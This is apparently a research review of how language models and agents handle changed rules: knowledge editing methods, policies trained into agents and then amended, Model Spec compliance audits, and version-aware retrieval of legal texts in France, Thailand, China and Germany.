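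so a high r means that restoring the layer brings back much of the answer's probability. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and numerical instances in layers 13 to 15. The two Qwen models showed almost the same pattern, and in LLaMA-3-8B the peaks were at layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16.

DMLE therefore makes two MEMIT-style updates. One writes the new formula and description together into the early layers, and the other writes the worked instance into the middle layers.

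The middle-layer peak may reflect arithmetic rather than a second stored copy of the rule. An instance prompt requires a calculation, and Wang and colleagues link the middle layers to numerical reasoning. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also reports differences between tracing facts and editing them.

The comparison with older methods has a bigger problem. ROME, MEMIT and the other baselines edited one form at a time, and the researchers averaged the results. DMLE received all three forms. A model that has been given only the new formula has to work out the description and the number 5 for itself, which is a harder task. A further experiment on Qwen2-7B helps to separate the effects:

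| What the researchers edited | Applied to numbers | Consistent across forms |
|---|---|---|
| One form at a time (MEMIT) | 39.9% | 19.6% |
| All three forms, in the same layers | 50.6% | 82.5% |
| All three forms, with instances in the middle layers | 63.9% | 84.9% |
| The same, with one shared update for formula and description (DMLE) | 64.6% | 87.6% |

Editing all three forms accounted for about 63 points of the 68-point improvement in consistency. The choice of layers mattered more for applying the rule, where it added about 13 points. The paper argues that an edit to a single block of layers is unlikely to update a rule coherently, but the edit in the second row reached 82.5% with a single block.

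The same caveat applies to prompting, which scored 27.2% for consistency when each prompt stated only one form of the rule. That score is weak evidence about prompts that give the formula, an explanation and a worked example. It also comes from a small model, and recent larger models follow prompts much more closely.

### Functions: documentation against worked examples

Updates to library functions give a more practical test, because a program can be run to see whether it works. In *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 161 updates to 54 Python functions, such as a new `reverse` option for a sorting function, and write 670 programming tasks that call for them. A solution counted only if it passed the tests with the new function installed and failed at least one with the old function. This rules out programs that would have worked without the update.

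ROME and MEMIT were not among the methods tested. They expect a fact with a subject, a relation and a short answer, whereas the solutions here averaged about 175 tokens (pieces of text). The researchers instead trained small code models further on each update. The results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on its first attempt, were:

| How the model received the update | Solved the task using the update | Solved unrelated programming tasks |
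|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.2% | 67.1% |
| Documentation in the prompt | 11.8% | Not tested |
| Training on the documentation | 3.6% | 56.4% |
| Training on two worked examples | 29.4% | 37.3% |

Training on the documentation taught the model almost nothing it could use. Training on worked examples helped a great deal but reduced the model's general programming ability by nearly half. An earlier DeepSeek model gained almost as much from the examples without losing ability.

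Some of the gain probably came from learning what the tasks looked like. In a smaller comparison, the model solved 9.6% of tasks after training only on examples of other updates, compared with 34.8% when the training included examples of the update being tested. The prompt contained only documentation, so the study doesn't show that training on examples beats putting the same examples in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, solved 58.7% with just the documentation.

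RuleEdit-200 is consistent with these results. A model learns to use a changed rule when the update includes examples of applying it, and learns much less when the update only states the rule. An organisation that wants to edit a return policy into a model should therefore prepare worked examples, including some near the return deadline, and test the model on different ones.

### Consequences that follow from other rules

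Another option is to edit a rule's consequences along with the rule. *ChainEdit*, by Dong, Shen and colleagues, uses logical rules to find facts linked to an edit and changes them too, which improved logical generalisation by more than 30% over earlier methods. For a statute, a lawyer would have to check that the list of consequences was right. Definitions are a particular worry because one amended definition can alter every provision that uses the term. In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues found that edits to a concept's definition did not carry over well to related concepts.

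Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues used software to extract logical rules from a database of facts (*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, June 2026). They then edited single facts in the model and tested it on what the rules implied. With constrained further training as the editing method, GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 out of 100 for word overlap on the edited facts and 0.5 on the implied ones.

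The test has serious weaknesses. One of its rules is that spouses share a nationality, so changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian should also make her husband Australian. In reality, a model that left him British would be right. One editing method reversed the pattern, scoring 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the implied ones. Edits that mostly failed are unlikely to have produced those implied facts, so the score must partly measure something else. The researchers tested only versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and they edited facts but never the rules themselves.

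### Older editing methods in recent models

In October 2026, Ye, Yang and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They applied ROME and MEMIT to four models, the most recent being Qwen3.5-9B. Earlier tests mostly had models continue an unfinished sentence, but Ye and colleagues asked questions in an ordinary chat and let the models answer at length. For example, after editing a model so that the musician Spike Hughes came from Philadelphia instead of London, they asked which famous food is associated with the city he comes from. The expected answer was cheesesteaks.

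A grading model scored how well each answer used the new fact. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 65.8 out of 100 after ROME edits and 60.8 after MEMIT edits, compared with 6.4 without editing. Scores tended to fall at the extremes; with ROME, 57% of answers received the top mark and 24% the lowest.

In 81% of the correct answers, the model first stated the edited fact and then reasoned from it. Once the model has written that Hughes comes from Philadelphia, that fact is part of the text it is working from, much as if the user had put it in the prompt. The improvement fits what *MQuAKE* found in 2023 about written reasoning, so it is perhaps less surprising than the paper suggests. With ROME and MEMIT, but not the other two editing methods, scores also rose with the general ability of the four models.

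The edits still spread to questions they should not have affected. When the researchers asked about a different property of the same subject, such as Hughes's profession, the MEMIT-edited Qwen model gave the edited answer a higher probability than the correct one in 75% of cases, up from 6% before editing. They measured this with unfinished sentences, so it may be less common in chat. If the shop's model were edited to say "14 days" about returns, it might also say it about delivery times, where the error could be hard to notice because the answer sounds just as reasonable.

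Ye and colleagues edited facts one at a time. If recent models can use an edited rule in the same way, they would first write that the return window is 14 days and then count from the date of purchase. Asking a recent model RuleEdit-200's questions in an ordinary chat would be a good way to test this.

### What carries over to laws and policies

Laws and policies may be easier to edit than the rules in RuleEdit-200 in one respect, because changing them contradicts less of what the model has learned. The edited rule gives 5 as the geometric mean of 9 and 16, but the geometric mean of two numbers always lies between them. A capable model may reject the edit because it conflicts with other mathematics. A new 14-day return window contradicts only the old window and whatever depends on it.

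In most other respects they are probably harder. Wang and colleagues chose rules that fit in a one-line formula and left out any that were long, heavily conditional or dependent on specialised assumptions, as much of any tax code is. A provision on when a tenant may object to a termination has no such formula, and two lawyers may disagree about how it applies. *CounterMoral* (2026) comes closer to social rules by editing moral judgements, but its main experiments used GPT-2 XL.

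The edited models in all these studies are small, with at most 20 billion parameters. Larger models may reason better from an edited rule, but only someone with access to the weights can edit them. A company that uses a closed commercial model can change the prompt but can't run MEMIT.

Legislatures also keep revising the same rules, so edits to the model accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made up to 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, one after another, and found that they increasingly disrupted the model's knowledge of other facts. The model also lost some earlier edits, though just over a third as many as with ROME. An organisation that edits a model each year to reflect new amendments would need to retest the rules it had not changed.

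None of these tests checks whether the model keeps the old rule for old cases. The geometric mean doesn't account for when a rule took effect, and reliability measures only whether the new answer replaces the old one. A perfectly reliable edit from 30 days to 14 could make the model apply the 14-day limit to the kettle bought in February and wrongly refuse it, which is a newer-version error. MEMIT does not accept two different answers for the same subject and relation in one batch, so an editor would have to treat "purchases before 1 March" and "purchases from 1 March" as separate subjects. The two rules might well interfere with each other, because edits spread easily between questions about one subject. To test this properly, a researcher would edit in both versions with their dates and then ask about kettles bought in February and in March.

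## A company policy trained into an agent and then changed

A shop's customer service agent has to apply the rules on return windows, exchanges, gift cards and fees, and recognise when a member of staff should take over. The shop can send its whole policy with every request, or it can train the model on the policy until the model can apply it without seeing the text. Researchers call the second approach internalisation.

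### Why operators train policies into the weights

The main reason to train a policy into a model instead of putting it in the prompt is cost. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the policies in commercial assistants' prompts run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a user's question typically has 50 to 200. Companies rarely publish these prompts, so the range is a rough guess. If it is right, the policy is 20 to 250 times as long as the question, and the operator pays to process it again with every request. Training a policy into a small model let the researchers shorten the prompts by up to 93.9%. An operator that already stores the processed policy and reuses it between requests would save less.

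Models also make mistakes with long policies in the prompt. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated airline agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, that charged a customer for a second checked bag even though the policy in its prompt gave silver members in economy class two free bags. Training on a policy can help a weak model a great deal. In one of the paper's tests, Qwen2.5-32B completed 7% of requests with a fairly simple policy in its prompt and 99% after training on that policy.

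When the company changes its policy, it can replace a prompt in minutes, but changing the weights tends to have side effects, as the experiments with single-rule edits show. The easiest remedy would be to leave the weights alone and describe the change in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works.

### How the CC-Gen tests work

The program CC-Gen generates artificial policies, together with customer records, tools and requests. To complete a request, the agent looks up records, calculates several values as the policy prescribes and passes them to a tool. The researchers can set how complicated the policy is. At the hardest workflow level, a calculation can depend on three nested conditions. For the shop, this could be a return fee that depends on whether the customer is a member, then on the price, and then on whether the box is open.

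The researchers trained models in two ways. One used only worked examples, up to 30,000, each containing a request, the reasoning and the correct actions. A label such as "#P12301" replaced the policy text, so the model had to learn which rules belonged to the label.

The other method first trained the model on material about the policy itself, including paraphrases, questions and answers, and thousands of short scenarios for each conditional rule. The model then trained on the same worked examples.

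Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of change. In an override, the prompt gives the label of the learned policy, says that parts of it have changed and states the new parts. In a substitution, the prompt contains a complete new policy and doesn't mention the old one. These are the results for Qwen-3-32B at the hardest workflow level, after training on 30,000 worked examples:

| Test | Untrained model, policy in the prompt | Worked examples only | Policy material, then worked examples |
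|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| Override | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| Substitution | 53% | 0% | 5% |

The paper lists the same 53% for the untrained model in all three tests. The researchers probably measured it once, on the original policy, and reused it. Reusing it is reasonable for substitution, because every policy is new to an untrained model. For an override, the untrained model might do somewhat worse than 53%, since it would have to combine a long document with an amendment.

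### What the low scores mean

The policies in this test have five kinds of task, each with five values to calculate, and a request counts as completed only if every action is correct. A model that gets each value right 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. If an override changes one of the five rules and the model gets that one wrong, it scores zero on the request even if it applies the other four perfectly. Models that scored zero may therefore have gotten most of the values right.

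To follow an override, the model must also recall the parts of the policy that have not changed. The model with both stages of training completed 47% of requests under the original policy, so it was unlikely to do much better than that after a partial change. Under the override, it completed about half as many. The ratio was similar when the researchers used only 1,000 worked examples (9% under the override and 16% under the original policy).

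Substitution is harder to explain, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. The model may have applied the old rules despite the new document, which would be a stale error. Or training may have made it worse at working from any policy in the prompt, since the worked examples contained only a label.

Wang and colleagues have evidence for the second explanation. They trained a model on a set of decision rules, and when they put the same rules into its prompt, its accuracy fell from 66% to 35%. The rules hadn't changed, so a conflict between old and new rules can't have caused this drop. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the failures under substitution followed the old policy, so the 0% and 5% are not rates of stale errors.

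The damage was fairly specific. Qwen-3-32B scored 44% before training and 43% to 45% afterwards on IFEval, a general test of following instructions, so an operator that checked only general abilities would have missed the damage.

### Why worked examples can fix behaviour

A worked example trains the model to act correctly but does little to teach it to state the rule. Suppose the shop trains its agent on thousands of old chats in which staff accepted returned kettles on days 12, 20 and 28 and refused them on day 35. The agent can learn to sort such cases without learning "The return window is 30 days" in a form that a new sentence could replace.

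If the examples include reasoning, the agent may learn to write "the window is 30 days" as a routine step and then act on it. To follow a notice in the prompt about a 14-day window, the agent then has to depart from a routine it has practised thousands of times, in examples where no notice changed the rule.

The scores on questions about the policy fit this account. The researchers asked the trained models how to calculate a certain value, for example, and another model graded the answers. The untrained model, with the policy in its prompt, scored 76 out of 100. The table shows what happened to the model with both stages of training as the number of worked examples grew:

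| Worked examples | Questions about the policy (out of 100) | Requests completed, original policy | Requests completed, override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 16% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 31 | 27% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 23 | 39% | 17% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 41% | 22% |
| 30,000 | 13 | 47% | 25% |

The model became better at applying the policy but worse at answering questions about it. Liu and colleagues conclude that worked examples tend to "hard-code task solutions". However, the override score in the last column rose, and it should have fallen if more practice simply made the old behaviour harder to change.

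The model may also have retained more knowledge than its answers showed. When trained only on worked examples, it scored zero on the questions even with 1,000 examples. At that point it could complete only 1% of requests, so it can hardly have formed a firm habit. Perhaps it tried to carry out a task instead of answering.

The decline was also avoidable. When the researchers mixed the policy material with the worked examples instead of using it in an earlier stage, the model still scored 61 on the questions after 30,000 examples. It completed 42% of requests under the original policy, five percentage points less than with separate stages. They don't report how this version handled overrides, which would have been a good test of whether a model that can still state its policy is easier to correct.

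### A method that copes better with changes

Wang and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model, with about 7 billion parameters, to apply policies to images. They trained it first on examples that included the policy text, then on worked examples without it, and finally with reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model generated half of its answers with the policy in the prompt, but they trained it on those answers as if the prompt had not included the policy.

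The researchers then changed some of the rules in the prompt. This table shows the scores, out of 100, for a policy written as a decision tree and for one about choosing software tools:

| Training | Decision tree, original | Decision tree, override | Tools, original | Tools, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 17.8 | 16.4 | 54.5 | 38.7 |
| All three stages | 77.8 | 59.4 | 76.0 | 58.9 |

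The model trained with all three stages lost 17 to 18 points when the rules changed, but lost nothing in a version of the decision tree with example pictures. Even the model trained only on worked examples kept most of its score on the tool policy. So training on worked examples doesn't inevitably lead to zeros like those in CC-Gen. The tests aren't directly comparable, though, because a CC-Gen request requires a series of correct actions, while these tests require a single decision or tool call.

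The evidence is limited in other ways. The two studies share several researchers at the University of Illinois and Amazon, and the models trained in both are Qwen models. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a few points may be noise. Their override and substitution tests used invented rules about numbered attributes, which a model can't connect with anything it knows about shops or airlines. Real policies might be easier to update because the model can make those connections, or harder because it would also have learned similar rules from ordinary text.

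Neither study checked for newer-version errors. A company might avoid them by using labels like those in CC-Gen to train both versions into the model, each under its own label, and having other software choose the label by purchase date. Liu and colleagues trained four separate policies into one model with almost no loss, but a model might more easily confuse two versions of the same policy that differ only in a number.

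### Training a developer's own rules into a model

AI developers face the same choice with the rules they write for their own models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both documents cover honesty, dangerous requests and whose instructions take priority, among other topics. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, OpenAI said it planned to publish new versions regularly.

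OpenAI trains safety rules into its reasoning models by a method called deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how developers build the training data. They give a reasoning model a user's request and the relevant policies, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. They then train a model on the request, reasoning and answer without the policy text, so the model learns to recall the relevant rule and reason from it. OpenAI's version then adds reinforcement learning.

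This resembles the training in CC-Gen, since both use examples of reasoning from a rule whose text is missing. A model trained this way might also have trouble with an amendment in its prompt. This is only an analogy, because OpenAI's models are much more capable and its safety rules are less mechanical. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) argues on general grounds that memorising a fixed specification is inflexible, because specifications differ between applications and change over time. It proposes having models read the specification at run time and reason about it before answering.

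### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels messages or answers as allowed or not. Developers usually train one on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy. The classifier learns the policy only from these labels, not from the policy's text, so developers have to get new labels and retrain the classifier when the policy changes.

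OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a policy and a piece of content together, reason about how the policy applies and give a verdict. A gaming forum that changes its rule on discussing cheats can edit the policy and apply the new version at once. OpenAI says it can update a policy in Safety Reasoner, a similar tool it uses internally, faster than it could retrain a classifier.

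This flexibility requires extra computing, and in some of OpenAI's launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than this approach. Its announcement reports accuracy under given policies but includes no test of whether the right verdicts change when a policy is amended.

A classifier of this kind also can't repair the model it supervises. If the shop's agent has learned the 30-day window, a classifier given the 14-day policy could stop a wrong promise before the customer sees it, but something else would have to write the correct reply.

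### After a developer revises its specification

No published test from 2026 appears to isolate how a model behaves after its developer revises the specification it was trained on. Such a test would compare how the model handles rules that changed with how it handles rules that stayed the same. The available studies measure old and new models against one version of the specification.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) comes closest to this case. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts based on the Model Spec and had another model grade the answers. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. They expected some increase because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained. They also credit real improvements in alignment, but don't estimate how much each factor contributed.

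*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an outside audit, used adversarial conversations and found a similar trend. The rate of Model Spec violations fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The audit could not determine the cause from outside either.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, considered the model's age directly. They used the Model Spec of 18 December 2025, which is 16 months newer than the version of GPT-4o they tested and four months older than GPT-5.5. On rules with mandatory wording such as "must", GPT-4o broke the rule in 41.5% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 31.7%. For two Claude models, which Anthropic had trained on its own rules, the rates were 22.0% and 23.2%.

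GPT-5.5 did not do better than models from a company that doesn't train on this document, which suggests that outdated training wasn't the main cause of GPT-4o's violations. General differences in how models respond to pressure probably matter more. The percentages seem to come from only about 82 answers per model, so chance could explain the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 on these rules, although GPT-5.5 also did better across the wider set. The absolute rates depend heavily on the grader. In a related comparison, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% across three grading models.

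A model that clearly violates the current text may not be following an older version. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour, so a model may never have followed a given rule. Rules in the Spec can also contradict each other. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) extracted 405 rules from the Spec and confirmed five conflicts in which no answer could satisfy both rules.

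A better test is possible because OpenAI publishes successive versions of the Spec. Researchers could write requests for which the old and new wording of a changed clause call for different answers, and add a comparison set on clauses that stayed the same. They would then give both sets to models trained before and after the revision. If the older models did much worse only on the changed clauses, and their answers matched the old wording, outdated training would be the likely cause. Xie and colleagues point out that the version of the Spec used for a given model is unknown, so outsiders would still have to guess which models belong in which group.

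## Finding the right version: retrieval from legal texts that keep changing

An organisation that retrieves a rule's text with each question doesn't have to retrain its model whenever the rule changes, but it needs a search system that returns the version governing the case. In the German tests, the system first discarded every version not in force on the relevant date. Ordinary search lacks this step and is poor at telling successive versions of a rule apart.

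### Why search confuses two versions

Most retrieval systems look for passages that resemble the question, as the similarity search in the German tests did. They compare the vectors that an embedding model produces for the question and for each passage. A common measure of how close two vectors a and b are is the cosine,

similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

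Comparing word counts shows roughly why a search can confuse two versions of a legal article. Suppose an article consists of 100 different words and an amendment replaces one of them. The two versions share 99 words, so their cosine similarity is 99 / (√100 × √100) = 0.99. A question will match both about equally well unless it contains the word that changed. Embedding models capture meaning as well as wording, but changing a number barely changes what a passage is about, so the two versions are likely to have similar embeddings too.

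*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives an example from French tax law. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) Article 219 of the tax code set the standard rate of corporate tax at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The article kept its number throughout, so a question about "article 219" doesn't identify which version is meant.

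Search can even favour the wrong version. In 2000, an amendment added housing to the list of social rights in Brazil's constitution. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) considers a user who asks whether the right to housing existed in 1999. The answer is no, but the word "housing" appears only in later versions of the list, so a similarity search may well rank one of those first.

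### Valid time and record time

Giving each version a start and end date solves much of this, but a system needs to store two kinds of date. Valid time is the period in which a rule has effect. Record time, which database researchers call transaction time, is the period in which the system holds an entry about the rule. When a change is retroactive, its valid time starts before its record time.

Suppose the shop refuses the March kettle on 30 March under its 14-day rule. After complaints, it announces on 5 April that 30 days will apply to all purchases since 1 March. Its records should then look like this:

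| Return window | Purchases covered (valid time) | In the records (record time) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Before 1 March | Throughout |
| 14 days | From 1 March | 10 February to 4 April |
| 30 days | From 1 March | Since 5 April |

If the customer comes back on 6 April, the shop should accept the kettle, which she bought on 10 March. A system that looks for the latest rule published by the date of purchase would find the 14-day limit and refuse her again. But a manager who wants to know whether the agent made a mistake on 30 March needs the entry that was on record that day. If the shop has overwritten it, the 30 March refusal will look like an error.

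Records can also lag behind the law by accident. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, found that Germany's free online collection of federal law had still not incorporated a data protection act in July 2025, over 14 months after the act took effect. A system that copied the collection would have marked the old text as current.

### French tax law in 32,436 versions

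Cymbler and colleagues downloaded every available version of each article in the French tax code, its annexes and the code of tax procedure, a total of 32,436 dated texts. One article, on tax-exempt income, has 94 versions. Some texts take effect as late as 2031, so a search that chose the latest version could return law that isn't yet in force.

Their benchmark has four kinds of question. A model may have to identify the articles behind a court decision, calculate a tax, give the value that applied on a certain date, or combine statutes with official guidance and case law. The main experiment uses 209 questions about values on a certain date, and an answer counts only if it contains the right article number and the right value. These are the averages for 11 models:

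| What the models received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question only | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| The right article in the version for the date | 99.1% |
| Five articles found by search, each in the version for the date | 98.3% |

The first two scores are low by design. The researchers dropped every question that any of the models answered correctly from memory in four attempts, and nearly all the questions they kept have answers that no longer appear in the current text. The scores therefore don't show how often models get ordinary questions about past tax law wrong. The paper's introduction says a leading model will reliably give today's rate of 25% when asked for the 2018 corporate tax rate, but a later section says the researchers avoided such well-known rates because leading models have memorised them.

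In the last row, the system used similarity and keyword search to find the article, then used the date to choose its version. Each method suited its task, and even the weakest model answered 95% of the questions correctly. The search missed the right text for only two questions, both about the same article. The questions made retrieval much easier, since 84% contained the article number and all specified the date, whereas most people who ask about their taxes give the year but not the article number.

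### How much the version matters in Thai cases

The answers to the French questions depend entirely on the version of the law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured how often real cases involve law that has since changed, by comparing the law cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since been amended or repealed. The figure was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions went back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions began in 2016.

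These figures count a decision as affected even if only one of its many citations has changed. Some amendments also leave the rule intact. For example, Thailand's marriage law used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman", and since 2025 it has divided it equally between the spouses. A court would divide the property the same way under either text.

In other cases the change decides the outcome. An insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that applies the current text to this case will wrongly award the money to the sister.

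Akarajaradwong and colleagues turned 1,670 decisions into test cases and gave them to 13 open models. Three other models graded the answers from 0 to 10 with the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination. The table shows how many points the models gained from the text in force on the day of the decision, compared with the current text:

| Law cited in the case | Cases | Gain when given the provisions | Gain when searching for them |
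|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

The gain of 0.25 points out of 10 is tiny compared with the French results, mostly because of how the researchers chose their questions. Of the 759 cases with amended law, 331 involved only a change of wording, where the version made no difference. In the other 428, the right version added 0.45 points. Many cases also depend on several provisions, of which only one may have changed. For repealed law, the current collection contains no text, so the larger gain there comes partly from having any text to read.

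Most of the difficulty also remained when models were given the right version. With the provisions the court itself used in the prompt, none of the 13 models averaged more than 5.8 points. A wider comparison tested 33 models on 500 of the 1,670 cases and let them search the law in force at the time. The best model scored 7.78, and the best open model scored 6.39.

The researchers also checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Although 44 include statutes in their answer keys, only 10 give a date for every question and only 9 record the version of the law. The researchers say none grades a model on which version it used. That seems too strong, because the German benchmark includes a score for the version applied and the Chinese one gives no credit for citing the wrong law. But both appeared in 2026, and the finding holds for most older benchmarks. On those, a model can get full marks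 for a citation with the right section number but the wrong version.

### Training a search agent to use dates

A model that writes its own searches has to include the date in them. *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, from May 2026, trains a small model (7 billion parameters) to do this for Chinese law. The resulting agent, LegalSearch-R1, can search the web and a collection of every historical version of 16 statutes, each version labelled with its period of validity.

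When the agent searches the statutes, another model extracts any dates from the query, and the system removes the versions that were not valid then. It ranks the remaining provisions by exact keywords, by similarity and by a standard formula for word matches. It then combines the three rankings:

score = 3 / (60 + keyword rank) + 2 / (60 + similarity rank) + 1 / (60 + word-match rank)

A provision that comes first in all three gets 6/61, or about 0.098. This formula doesn't include a date, so the choice of version depends on the filter.

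The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 3,584 questions, rewarding correct final answers. During training, the number of searches that mentioned a date rose from about 100 to over 250. In one inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the agent found through a web search that the Civil Code had changed the priority of notarised wills. It then retrieved the old Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarised one, and decided the case correctly.

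The biggest gain was in reciting a provision as it stood in a given year. LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.73 out of 100 for overlap with the official wording, compared with 63.30 for the next best model, DeepSeek V3.2, which had no search tools. An agent that can look up the exact text should do well at reciting it, so this score is weak evidence of what the training added.

On the other six tasks, the agent averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek, a much larger model, averaged 48.4. The agent led in predicting charges and the applicable articles, but several models did better at answering legal questions and analysing cases. Its average is still a good result for a model of its size. The agent covers only Chinese statutes, and its collection contains no court decisions.

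### Which date the filter should use

A date filter works only once someone has decided which event's date to use, and that is often the legal question itself. The French questions specify the date, so the problem doesn't arise. The Thai benchmark uses the date of the court's decision, but some of its cases rest on law that had already been repealed by then, presumably because the events took place before the repeal. In those cases, filtering strictly by the decision date would remove the text that the court applied.

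Sometimes retrieving the law as of a single date is not enough. German criminal courts have to compare the law at the time of the offence with the law at the time of sentencing and apply the more lenient one. If the maximum sentence was five years when the defendant committed the offence and is three years now, the court needs both texts to see that three years is the limit. A filter set to either date would return only one of them.

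A rule's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. The wording of Brazil's presumption of innocence dates from 1988. According to de Martim, the courts allowed imprisonment after a failed first appeal in 1991, ruled it out in 2009, allowed it again in 2016 and ruled it out again in 2019. A filter on versions of the text would return the same wording for all four years. De Martim proposes storing court rulings as dated events alongside amendments, though the paper doesn't test such a system.

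These objections count against letting a filter make the final choice, but it can still narrow the search. A system could retrieve the version for each date that might matter, along with any transitional rules. The model or a lawyer would then choose among two or three texts instead of 94.

### When the search returns an outdated document

If the filter fails, the model may receive a rule that no longer applies. Ahmed and colleagues showed in medical tests that outdated advice can overturn correct answers. They also tested 100 changes in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly without a document.

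When given one outdated document and told to follow it, four open models changed 17% to 91% of their correct answers, depending on the model and subject. They changed the fewest on software questions, at 17% to 35%. Larger models did not consistently change fewer answers than smaller ones. The models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so high accuracy with current documents doesn't show that a model can recognise an outdated one.

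The highest rates are less surprising given that the models were instructed to prefer the document to their own knowledge, and a heading described the outdated text as the "most current" documentation. Many operators write similar instructions to stop a model from using superseded rules, but these instructions also leave it with little protection if the search returns a superseded rule.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to improve the search results by having a ranking system favour recent documents. They gave it one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. Favouring recent documents is also wrong when an older rule governs the case. It would help with the March kettle under the original 14-day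 rule but could hide the text that entitles the February customer to a refund.

### Whether a second model notices

Some operators have a second model, often called a judge, check each answer before the user sees it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether such judges detect that an answer cites a replaced document. The test used 48 replacements among the technical standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which keeps an exact record of each replacement.

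Each judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. With a correct line from the record, all four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have caught them all. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as being in force. This is how many of those 24 the judges caught:

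| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | With the faulty record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record, and they usually approved the outdated citation without comment. Changing "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded" hardly helped. The warning worked for three of the judges, but it also raised GPT-5.5's false alarms from zero to eight on 48 documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 seems to have gone back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the record.

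A model used to judge answers can also reject old documents that were valid on the date in question. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents for a date before their replacement. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms from 43 to five.

Internet standards are probably an easy case, since a new standard often repeats the title and much of the summary of the old one. Gemma detected 29 of 33 replacements when the titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of 15 when they differed. Contracts may be harder, since an amendment may look nothing like the original.

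### Who assembles the versions

A search by date requires a full text for every period, and legislatures often don't publish one. An amending act may say only that "5,000" replaces "3,000" in a certain section. Applying such instructions to produce the full current text is called consolidation. In France, officials do this by hand, according to *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023), and the result has no legal force, because only the original act and its amendments are authentic. The high scores on French tax law therefore depend on years of human work.

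Prior and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1-mini could apply amendments to four German statutes. They gave it the old text of a section and the amendment, then compared its output with the published new version. The model got 50.3% of 908 single amendments exactly right. It got 20.5% right of 117 chains, in which it had to apply an average of 2.8 amendments in sequence. Accumulated errors can explain the drop, since about 21% of the chains would be exact if each step succeeded independently at the single-amendment rate for its statute.

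The inexact texts were very similar to the correct ones, with average scores of 0.93 to 0.98 for single amendments, depending on the measure. As with search, similarity is a poor guide to whether a legal text is right. A lawyer reviewed 100 of the inexact texts and judged that 48 changed the law materially, for example by altering a threshold or turning "may" into "must". Another 27 had almost no legal effect. Most of the errors would have been easy to correct once found.

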